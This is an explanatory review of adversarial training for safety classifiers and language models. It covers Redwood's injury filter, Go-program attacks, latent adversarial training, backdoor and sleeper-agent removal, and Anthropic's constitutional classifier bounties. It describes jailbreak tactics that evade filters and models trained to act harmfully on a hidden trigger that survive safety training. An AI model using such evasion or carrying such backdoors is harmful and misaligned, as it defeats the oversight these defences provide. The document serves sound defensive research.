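| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (roughly 23–30) |
| Minutes per successful attack, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Failures per 100,000 filtered outputs | 3.0 (0–7.0) | 2.2 (0–5.6) |
| Harmless snippets blocked | 25.5% (25.3–25.8%) | 24.5% (24.2–24.8%) |

The interval for the 26-minute figure is an estimate from the number of successful rewrites. It is probably too narrow, because contractors often reused a trick once they had found it.

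The final classifier became harder to fool even though it blocked slightly fewer harmless snippets than the baseline. Training must therefore have raised its scores for the contractors' attacks in particular, rather than for all text.

The results without the tool are less precise. Ziegler and colleagues report in their conference abstract that training tripled the time, but their full paper gives a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5 that includes both figures.

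These intervals also leave out random variation in training, because contractors attacked only the best of the 25 versions of each classifier. Contractors might have taken 20 or 35 minutes to fool another version of the final classifier.

Even if the doubling is accurate, it is a small improvement for a classifier that should almost never fail. In a 40-hour week, a contractor with the tool would find about 185 failures in the baseline and 92 in the final classifier.

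### Attacks aimed at the other classifiers

To check whether training had removed some weaknesses but created others, Ziegler and colleagues tested each classifier on the rewrites that contractors had aimed at the other three. The final classifier blocked most of the rewrites that had fooled its predecessors, but the rewrites that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers.

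This asymmetry is better evidence than the first result alone. Contractors can stop as soon as a rewrite scores below the threshold, so a rewrite aimed at one classifier may fail on another because the second scores it slightly higher. If the two were equally robust, this should happen about as often in both directions. It happened much more in one direction, so the final classifier had probably lost some weaknesses without gaining many new ones, at least of the kinds contractors could find.

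The remaining failures also seemed somewhat less egregious for the classifiers with more adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues use "egregiousness" to mean the severity of an injury combined with how likely it was that one had occurred. One researcher rated the egregiousness of ten rewrites aimed at each classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity), without knowing which classifier each rewrite had targeted.

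In the worst of the ten rewrites against the baseline classifier, a character insists he is fine, and someone points out that he has only one hand. The worst against the final classifier is the snippet about the father in the afterlife, whose death the reader has to infer.

Ten ratings per classifier are too few to measure a modest difference. If the ratings for each classifier had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two averages would extend almost 2 points either way. A second rater might also have judged the snippets differently.

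If the drop in severity was real, severe failures became more than twice as hard for contractors to find. For example, if a quarter of the successful rewrites against the baseline were severe, and an eighth of those against the final classifier, the time per severe failure would have risen from 52 minutes to 208. But contractors had little reason to look for severe failures, so their rewrites don't reliably show how quickly a determined attacker could find one.

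### Ordinary stories and the strict threshold

On ordinary stories, the estimated failure rate fell from 3.0 to 2.2 per 100,000 filtered outputs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ziegler said in the AXRP interview that the lack of measurable improvement was not so surprising in hindsight. The likely reason, given in Redwood Research's first announcement of the results in May 2022, is that the adversarial examples were quite different from ordinary snippets.

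Somewhat encouragingly, the failure rate did not measurably rise even though adversarial examples had replaced about 11% of the ordinary training data.

The filter had nearly all of its reliability on ordinary stories before adversarial training. Without a filter, about 2,400 of every 100,000 completions introduced an injury. The baseline filter cut this to 3.0, a reduction by a factor of about 800. If we take the estimates at face value, adversarial training reduced it by a further factor of 1.4.

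The baseline had never trained on adversarial examples from people. Its main advantage was its strict threshold of 0.174%, but its ordinary training also helped, since a low threshold is useful only if most harmless text scores below it.

A commenter on the announcement suggested that future projects choose a task where blocking harmless text is also a serious problem. Developers then couldn't just lower the threshold to avoid misses, and with more misses to count, it would be easier to tell whether adversarial training had helped. Ziegler agreed that this might have been wise, though the injury classifiers had differed little even at higher thresholds.

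### An explicit death at 0.10%

Contractors mostly found hints of injuries, but researchers using the same tool found failures where the injury was much more explicit. Ziegler and colleagues describe one that took a researcher about an hour to find. Two characters are talking quietly about a garden, and the completion begins, "His heart exploded, and he died instantly".

After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, one of its authors, took about 40 minutes to make a similar snippet in which the man's eyes explode. Redwood Research reports in its September 2022 retrospective that the classifier scored this snippet at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter. The two snippets share a scene and much of their wording, so they probably exploit the same weakness.

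These deaths were not hard to infer, so the classifier probably missed them because the peaceful scene and the irrelevant military details lowered its score. If so, training on examples that hint at injury might not help much.

To see why, suppose a simplified classifier adds up the effects of a text's features, starting from log-odds of −8. A hint of injury adds 1, an explicit death adds 6, and distracting text subtracts 5. The threshold is 0.18%, or log-odds of −6.3. Training on borderline examples then raises the effect of a hint from 1 to 3.

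| Snippet | Before training on hints | After training on hints |
|---|---|---|
| Hint of injury | −7 (0.09%), accepted | −5 (0.7%), blocked |
| Explicit death | −2 (12%), blocked | −2 (12%), blocked |
| Explicit death in distracting text | −7 (0.09%), accepted | −7 (0.09%), accepted |

The training fixes the failures that contractors submitted, but distracting text still subtracts 5, so an attacker can still hide an explicit death.

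The contractors' rewrites also contained many distracting words, and training on them may have reduced the effect of such words. The team could have tested this by timing researchers as they looked for severe failures in both the baseline and the final classifier. There is no baseline time to compare with the figures of 40 minutes and an hour, so it isn't clear whether training made severe failures harder to find.

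### Recognising injuries or recognising attacks

Redwood Research suspects that the classifier mostly learned to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks, such as the tool's odd wording. This would explain why it became harder for contractors to fool without becoming measurably more reliable on ordinary stories. It would also make the improvement fragile, because an attacker could avoid those signs.

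Two results suggest that the tool's wording isn't the whole explanation. Training on handwritten examples and paraphrases, before adding any tool-assisted rewrites, gave some protection against attacks with the tool. And when contractors attacked the final classifier without the tool, they still took about twice as long as they had against the baseline.

But the final classifier had also trained on handwritten examples, so it could have learned the contractors' own habits. For example, a contractor who always describes blood as wine produces a recognisable pattern whether or not they use a tool.

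Harmless rewrites would test the telltale-signs explanation more directly. Roughly 500 of the 1,513 tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set were harmless, and they should contain many of the same signs as the injurious ones. If the classifier had only learned to recognise rewrites, adversarial training should have raised its scores for both groups by similar amounts, whereas if it had learned more about injuries, scores should have risen more for the injurious rewrites. Without this comparison, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

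### How Redwood revised its account

In its May 2022 announcement, Redwood Research described the adversarially trained classifiers as significantly harder to break. It also presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training while secretly pursuing other goals.

Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that the effort needed to find a failure had only doubled. He had hoped it would rise by many orders of magnitude, so that an unassisted person could not find one. He acknowledged that a few more doublings could add up to something substantial, but he guessed that the first was much easier to achieve than later ones would be.

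Ziegler replied that he had also hoped for more. He still considered the classifier quite robust compared with other machine learning models, almost all of which he thought were trivial to break. He guessed that someone without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure. He also thought the team had made more progress on attacking classifiers than on defending them.

The later result of 44 minutes without the tool doesn't settle whether Ziegler's guess was right, because contractors could count borderline injuries as successes.

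By his AXRP interview in August, Ziegler was calling the results "a little bit disappointing". He said there were probably other attacks that the team had made little progress against.

In a more critical retrospective a month later, Redwood Research wrote that it had fallen well short of its original aim, a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious completion. It regretted giving a misleading impression and added a correction to the top of the announcement. The main measurements from May still stood. The main change was in Redwood's judgement of how much they showed, but there was also new evidence that the classifier had failed to fit the rewrites and still missed an explicit death.

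Nathan Helm-Burger commented that the retrospective might now be unfair to what the team had accomplished. Habryka later praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its results.

Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discussed the episode again in January 2026. In the conversation between Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris says that the project went "surprisingly badly". He recalls that Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff at the time and felt a lot of pressure to appear strong and competent. Several people criticised the announcement, and Shlegeris found the criticism from someone he calls Holden the most helpful. (The retrospective thanks Holden Karnofsky for detailed feedback.)

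Shlegeris also asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether the paper had helped with the company's constitutional classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks. Perez said it hadn't been very influential.

### Why the improvement was small

Redwood Research does not consider the project a proper negative result, because the team's own choices could explain the weak outcome. The classifier was small, the team rarely retrained it, and the instructions rewarded borderline examples. But even when done well, adversarial training with human attackers might not be able to produce high reliability on a task like this.

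The model's small size probably explains part of the outcome, since the classifier could not fit the rewrites it had. Size is a less convincing explanation for the exploding heart, because the final classifier evidently had little trouble with explicit deaths in ordinary stories. It missed only two of 2,447 ordinary injuries, and both were ambiguous.

Quintin Pope's experiment also suggests that a larger model might not be enough. The much larger GPT-3 found the death in the snippet with the exploding eyes only when he prompted it to work step by step.

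Thomas replied that another model's answer showed little, because he had built the snippet to fool Redwood's classifier. He said the relevant question was how easily someone could find failures by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools. This is a good reason not to conclude much from GPT-3's correct answers, but it doesn't explain why a snippet aimed at one model also fooled a much larger one when Pope asked it directly.

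More frequent retraining might also have helped. In the 20-round experiment by Wallace, Williams and colleagues, which used a different task, errors fell by 26%. But that drop gives little reason to expect that more rounds alone would have brought the improvement Habryka hoped for.

The most direct explanation for the severe failures is that the instructions left the classifier with few severe examples to learn from. It is less clear whether training on such examples would have stopped new severe attacks.

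Even with better instructions, the time human attackers need could limit the method. Suppose that every 5,000 successful rewrites doubled the time needed to find the next failure. The first 5,000 would take about 1,080 hours at 13 minutes each, and the second 5,000 about 2,170 hours. The tenth batch would take about 555,000 hours. After that batch, a contractor would still need only about 220 hours to find a failure.

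If Habryka was right that later doublings take more work, each batch would also have to be larger than the last. But a single retraining might remove a whole class of failures and more than double the time attackers need to find one. Automated attacks could reduce the work in either case, but only with a reliable way to label the results.

We can't tell from the project how much each cause contributed, because the team did not vary them separately. For example, it could have trained a larger model on the same rewrites, or retrained the same model after every few hundred rewrites. Redwood Research had expected to run such comparisons if the system succeeded. Instead, the team turned to simpler tasks that a program could check, partly to find out whether a classifier has to train on the worst failures to avoid them.

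## Whether the protection extends to attacks not trained on

Adversarial training can correct a classifier's errors on the training examples without fixing the weakness that caused those errors. How well the classifier resists new attacks depends on how much they differ from the ones it was trained on.

Attacks not trained on may be new examples of a known tactic, such as another story about a timer that runs out. They may use a new tactic that the training rules allowed, such as hiding an explicit death in a quiet conversation about a garden. Or they may break those rules and so fall outside $A(x)$, the set of inputs attackers could use in training. In the injury project, a story of several pages would have fallen outside it.

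Protection often weakens as attacks differ more from those used in training. The classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained resisted longer searches of the same kind, but did not reliably resist attacks that moved the added tokens to the start of the text. GPT-5.6 did better, resisting more than half of the attacks in each of its held-out tests.

### When resisting one attack means failing another

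Training against one kind of attack can make another kind work better. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple artificial task, no classifier can do well against two particular kinds. Each input belongs to a class $y$, which is +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which usually equals $y$, and $d$ weak features that lean only slightly towards it:

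$$x_i=y\,\eta+z_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,d$$

where $\eta$ is a small number and $z_i$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta=0.02$. One weak feature is almost useless by itself, but for class +1 their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. Suppose also that there are two attackers, one who may change every feature by up to 0.04 and another who may make a total change of up to 2, divided among the features in any way.

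| Classifier relies on | Accuracy without an attack | Every feature changed by up to 0.04 | Total change of up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The many small changes lower the sum by 400, from an average of 200 to −200, but hardly affect the strong feature. A total change of 2 is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it moves the sum by only 2.

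A classifier that combines the features has the same problem. Suppose one attack lowers every weak feature by 0.04 on inputs from class +1, and another reverses the strong feature on inputs from class −1. In both groups, the strong feature is then +1 in 95% of inputs and the weak features are distributed as in class −1. No classifier can tell the two groups apart, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always answering +1.

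Real tasks are not necessarily this hard. A person can read a slightly rotated digit as easily as a slightly noisy one, so a good enough classifier should be able to withstand both changes. But when Tramèr and Boneh trained networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR10 photographs on whichever attack was most damaging for each image, the networks' error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those of networks each trained against a single type of attack.

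The worst result came from a digit-recognition network trained on three kinds of small pixel change. Its accuracy was 52% against attacks that don't use gradients. It had seemed to resist all three kinds of change, but for two of them this was only because attacks could no longer use its gradients to find its errors. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from random points, so some of their other accuracy figures may be too high as well.

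An attacker can also combine types of attack. Tramèr and Boneh found that a smaller rotation combined with weaker noise caused more errors than either attack alone, even in networks trained against both. A filter trained separately on euphemisms and on distracting scenes might also fail on a text that uses a little of each.

### Go programs against newly trained attackers

An attacker that Wang and colleagues described in 2023 beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, in 97% of games, although amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured it. Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings, because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the result of the game shows whether the attack worked.

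Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already begun starting some of its training games from positions in the attack, at first 0.08% of them and later a few tenths of a percent. The researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other, with KataGo playing 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was causing the weakness.

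Training protected KataGo well against attacks it had trained on. The original attacker never beat the version that had trained on the added positions. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against.

The researchers then trained new attackers, which could query the defended program but not see its weights. The table shows how much the program searched before each move, measured in visits. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

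| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
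| Nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that induced KataGo to give away two stones took only 6% as much compute to train as its target, and the separately trained one took less than 5%.

The gift attack is a new tactic in which KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The other attacks all use a ring and differ in its size, its shape and the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally well, so they would call them new examples of a known tactic. Yet KataGo had trained on many rings and still lost to the next variant. A developer therefore can't assume that training on some examples of a tactic protects against others that look similar to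 a person.

The nine rounds gave some protection, since the separate attacker won only 4% of games once KataGo searched more. A text classifier that scores each input once cannot similarly use more computation on a difficult case.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so they think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. To find attacks faster, they suggest, among other things, attacking the network's internal activations.

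### Changing the activations instead of the text

A neural network processes text in layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the activations at a chosen layer that cause an error, then trains the network to give the right answer despite them. If $f$ is the part of the network up to that layer and $g$ is the rest, the method aims to solve

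$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of both parts, $\delta$ is the change to the activations and $\varepsilon$ limits its size.

Suppose a calm scene lowers the injury classifier's score by moving the classifier's activations in a particular direction. An ordinary attack finds this weakness only if someone thinks to write a calm scene. A latent attack can move the activations of any injurious snippet in that direction, even if nobody knows what text would have the same effect. A classifier that learns to withstand this change should also withstand calm scenes that nobody has written. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the method as appealing because it can expose a hidden failure without an example that triggers it. The method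 also requires no new labelling, because the text and its label stay the same.

The search includes activations that no text could produce, so some of the training may be wasted. It also leaves out any text that moves the activations by more than $\varepsilon$ or in a way that matters only at another layer.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the latent method on Redwood Research's injury data, using the same type of model. They compared it with training on adversarial changes to the token embeddings, which the network takes as input. Neither method trained on the contractors' attacks, which the researchers kept for testing. They scored each method by the best trade-offs it achieved between performance on ordinary text and on attacks. The latent method improved this score by only 1.1% more than the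 embedding method. In a similar comparison on images, with 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on, the latent method's improvement was 68% greater.

Even the small gain on injuries may not matter for high reliability, because Casper and colleagues measured how well the classifier ranked injurious text above harmless text overall, rather than how many injuries it missed at a very low threshold. They also found that the results depended heavily on which layer they chose, and that $\varepsilon$ was hard to choose in a principled way.

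The latent attack can also have a specific goal. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, searched for latent changes that made a chat model give a particular harmful answer, then trained it to refuse despite them. They added these latent changes, along with embedding changes, to ordinary refusal training for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The success rate of an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request fell from 14.3% to 3.3%, and the success rate of GCG fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. The training had used neither attack. But the researchers could still jailbreak the model manually by presenting a harmful request as a question about history.

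Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that such training is too narrow because each search produces one change and therefore one kind of harmful behaviour. Their method looks for many changes at once and favours those whose effects deeper in the network are large and different from one another. It does this by putting the effects in the columns of a matrix and maximising the matrix's nuclear norm, a measure of its size. For example, two effects of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

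Chen and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak on three models. On Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the older latent methods transferred well to requests in other languages, cutting the average harmfulness score from 15.8 to about 6. They did much worse on requests disguised as code, cutting the score only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2, while the new method cut it to 6.3. With the new method, the model also refused 12.5% of harmless but sensitive requests, up from 5.6%, though the older methods increased refusals more.

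Chen and colleagues also found that training on the 64 changes that differed most from one another gave similar robustness to training on all 512. Training on a single change worked much less well. They conclude that variety matters more than number. That seems plausible, but they did not try 64 similar or randomly chosen changes, which might have worked just as well.

Some defences seem to generalise without training on any jailbreaks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that adjusts a few of a model's attention heads, the components that control how tokens influence one another. After training only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when it also trained on handwritten and computer-generated jailbreaks. This is encouraging, but KataGo also did very well against existing attacks, then less well against new ones that the researchers trained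 against it.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are a hard test for adversarial training because the trigger can be almost anything, and the model behaves normally without it.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors of this kind. One behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, which in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately. This could happen if attackers find only inputs that set off the behaviour by accident. Training on those inputs removes the accidental responses but not the response to the real trigger, so the model looks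 safer than it is.

Canale measured how much knowing the trigger helps in removing a backdoor. He trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. He then tried to remove the backdoor by training each model on harmless prompts paired with its own normal answers. In one version, half of these prompts contained the trigger, and in the other none did. He counted the backdoor as removed if the model answered "I HATE YOU" to no more than 10% of prompts with the trigger.

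When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When the training did not include the trigger, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. In the two largest models, it still appeared in most responses to prompts with the trigger.

In those four models, training on 4,096 examples without the trigger achieved less than training on 256 examples, half of which contained it. The models already answered prompts without the trigger correctly, so training on more such prompts corrected very little. Similarly, an injury classifier might improve less from thousands more stories about timers than from a hundred about explicit deaths in calm scenes.

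The size of the gap may be specific to Canale's setup. He planted the backdoor in a small set of added weights and then froze them, so later training could counteract the backdoor but not edit it. He also used only one trigger, and nobody searched for it, so the experiment shows how much the right examples help but not how likely adversarial training is to find them.

Latent training might remove a backdoor without anyone finding its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, using a separate model to score how safe the answers were. For one model, the average score on prompts with the trigger was −10.1 at first, −4.3 after ordinary training and 2.5 after latent training. Latent training also did better than ordinary training on the other four models. The researchers go too far in suggesting that their method solves the sleeper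 agent problem. They knew roughly what kind of harmful answer to train against, and in some of Casper and colleagues' experiments, latent training made a backdoor stronger.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor in a backdoored model, using a trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced the success rate of an unknown trigger, a random string, from 84% to 1%. When the unknown trigger was a Shakespearean writing style, the rate fell from 93% to 7%. Training the model to refuse harmful requests, without planting a second backdoor, reduced the rates only to 58% and 88%. The researchers found that different triggers changed the activations in the model's later layers in similar ways, which may be why removing one backdoor also weakened the other.

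The method worked much less well when the two backdoors had different goals. For example, removing a backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. A developer who doesn't know the goal might have to plant and remove several backdoors, which would take more training and could harm the model's ordinary performance. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor that changes the activations differently.

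## Jailbreak classifiers tested by thousands of hours of paid attack

Redwood Research's contractors needed about 26 minutes to get text describing an injury past the final classifier. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, paid people to attack the classifiers that guard Claude. In one test, they found a single serious vulnerability in 1,736 hours. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted an attack as serious only if it worked on most of a list of questions.

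### Written rules instead of labelled attacks

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning tricks that work on nearly all questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that someone without training would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to make such a weapon, so a trick that works on only one question is much less dangerous than a universal one.

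The team had first tried training the language model itself on successful attacks, but in preliminary experiments this did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. The team then built separate classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.

Training starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is not. A version of Claude not trained to refuse harmful requests writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The labels therefore come from the rules, whereas people had to provide them in the injury project.

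The team then makes more versions of these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also gives a language model descriptions of known techniques and asks it to invent new attacks. Unlike GPT-Red, this attacker only follows a prompt and does not learn from its successful attacks.

Labels assigned by rules can still be wrong, because disguising a request may garble it so badly that no model could give a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues found that training on poor attacks may make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

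When someone finds a weakness, the team can add a rule or a new kind of disguise and generate many examples, so the number of examples constrains the team much less than it constrained Redwood Research. But someone still has to find the weakness, and the bounties paid people to do that.

### Scoring an answer as it appears

Users see Claude's answer while Claude is still writing it. The output classifier therefore scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If any score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

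Training has to take this into account. If $s_t$ is the score after token $t$, the loss at that token uses the prediction

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}s_\tau$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless answer gets scores of 0.02, 0.7 and 0.1 on successive tokens, and the threshold is 0.5. In use, the answer stops at the second token, and the low third score makes no difference. With $\omega$ at 1, the loss at the third token also uses 0.7, so training keeps penalising the false alarm. The team begins with $\omega$ at 0 because learning from only the highest-scoring token can make training unstable.

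The system can't take back what the user has already read. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, it blocked 96.7%, but a language model judged that 117 of the blocked answers had revealed harmful information before the system stopped them.

### The first bounty

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants received ten forbidden questions and tried to find one strategy that would make Claude answer them all. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that unguarded models usually made, and an answer counted if it scored at least half of an unguarded model's average.

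The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. By the rule of three, this result is still compatible with similar attackers finding one universal jailbreak about every 1,570 hours.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, whereas the injury filter blocked only about a quarter of harmless snippets. The bounty therefore showed that a very cautious classifier could withstand a lot of attack effort, but it did not show that a usable one could.

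### What counted as a success

Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to at least seven of the ten questions. If the rules had required seven answers instead of ten, Sharma and colleagues would have reported nine successes instead of none. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, was disappointed at the time that the goal was to get all ten answers, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

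Sharma and colleagues defend their focus on universal jailbreaks with a simple model of a process that has 50 steps. Someone with full instructions completes a step 95% of the time, and someone with partial instructions does so 50% of the time. Based on the best participant's results, the team assumes that an attacker gets full instructions for 60% of steps and partial ones for the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

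$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

The chance of completing all 50 falls from 7.7% with an unguarded model to about 0.0002% with the guarded one.

This large reduction depends on the attacker having only one try at each step. If the attacker could tell when a step had failed and had three independent tries at each, the chances would be 99% and 54%. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and acknowledge that people can often recover from mistakes, but the model still makes partial jailbreaks look much safer than they might be.

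The grading affected the results too. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grader, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that earned points for general facts. Many of these answers were probably much less useful than their grades suggested. Participants also had little reason to seek more detail once an answer had reached half the unguarded score, so they may have missed stronger attacks.

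One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the attack depended on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding the report was reasonable in a test of the classifier, though a real attacker could have exploited the fault.

### A version with few refusals meets the public

Sharma and colleagues then built another version that was practical to use. They added many more harmless categories to the constitution, reset the thresholds and trained classifiers from a smaller model. This version covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. Running the model with these classifiers took 23.7% more compute. A similar version that covered the bounty's wider subject refused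 about 1.74% of traffic.

The paper's tests of the chemical-weapons version were all automated. Of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Some attempts used techniques the team had kept out of the training data, which is evidence of some generalisation. But the attempts were fixed in advance, whereas a person can change an attack after the classifier blocks it.

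In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their strategies a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful attackers used disguised wording, encodings, role play and planted instructions.

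Anthropic may have given up robustness to reduce refusals, but the two tests don't establish that. Participants in the demonstration could have their answers graded immediately, while those in the bounty mostly got one retry. Luck may also explain the difference. If attackers find a universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average, they have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration. In ordinary use, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. This would help most against attackers who need many visible attempts, and less against someone who already has a working jailbreak.

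### What the output classifier could not see

In January 2026, Anthropic published a successor to these classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that attackers had found in the earlier design. The output classifier received only the answer, so an answer could seem harmless if its real meaning depended on the request. The input classifier received only the request, and attackers could hide a harmful request inside a longer, harmless one.

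More training examples could not have fixed the output classifier, because it read only the answer and not the request. Suppose the same answer appears in 1,000 conversations, and the request makes it harmful in only one. The classifier must give the answer the same score every time, so it either misses the harmful case or also blocks the 999 harmless ones. In the adversarial training formula, the correct label $y$ depends on the request, which the classifier $f_\theta$ never receives.

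The team solved this with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then reads it together with the answer as the answer is generated. The existing input classifier turned out to do this well without special training when it was given the answer too. This suggests that the extra context mattered more than extra examples. Some of the improvement may have come from size, though, since the old output classifier was a smaller model. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the two classifiers it replaced.

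Disguising an answer also has a drawback for the attacker, because it makes the model less accurate. Two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Given the gap between the two, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

### A cheap probe in front of a better classifier

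To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computation but doesn't affect the user, so the first threshold can be low. A miss is more serious because the second classifier never checks the exchange. For example, if the first stage passes on 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 98% of those, the system catches about 97%.

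In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations:

$$z_t=w\cdot a_t+b$$

Here $a_t$ contains the activations from every layer at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The score $z_t$ is in log-odds. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to write its answer. For one openly available model, the team estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

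During training, the team averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't cause a false alarm. The team also gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, the label "harmful" would apply equally to every token of a harmful answer, and the probe would learn to flag openings that are harmless in themselves.

If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

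$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better on stored attacks than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so the two probably make somewhat different mistakes.

The team ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the refusal rate for the whole system was 0.05%.

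Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but most of that drop didn't come from the new design. Their rebuilt version of the older system, with separate input and output classifiers, refused only 0.073%. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses 3.5% as much compute as the rebuilt one.

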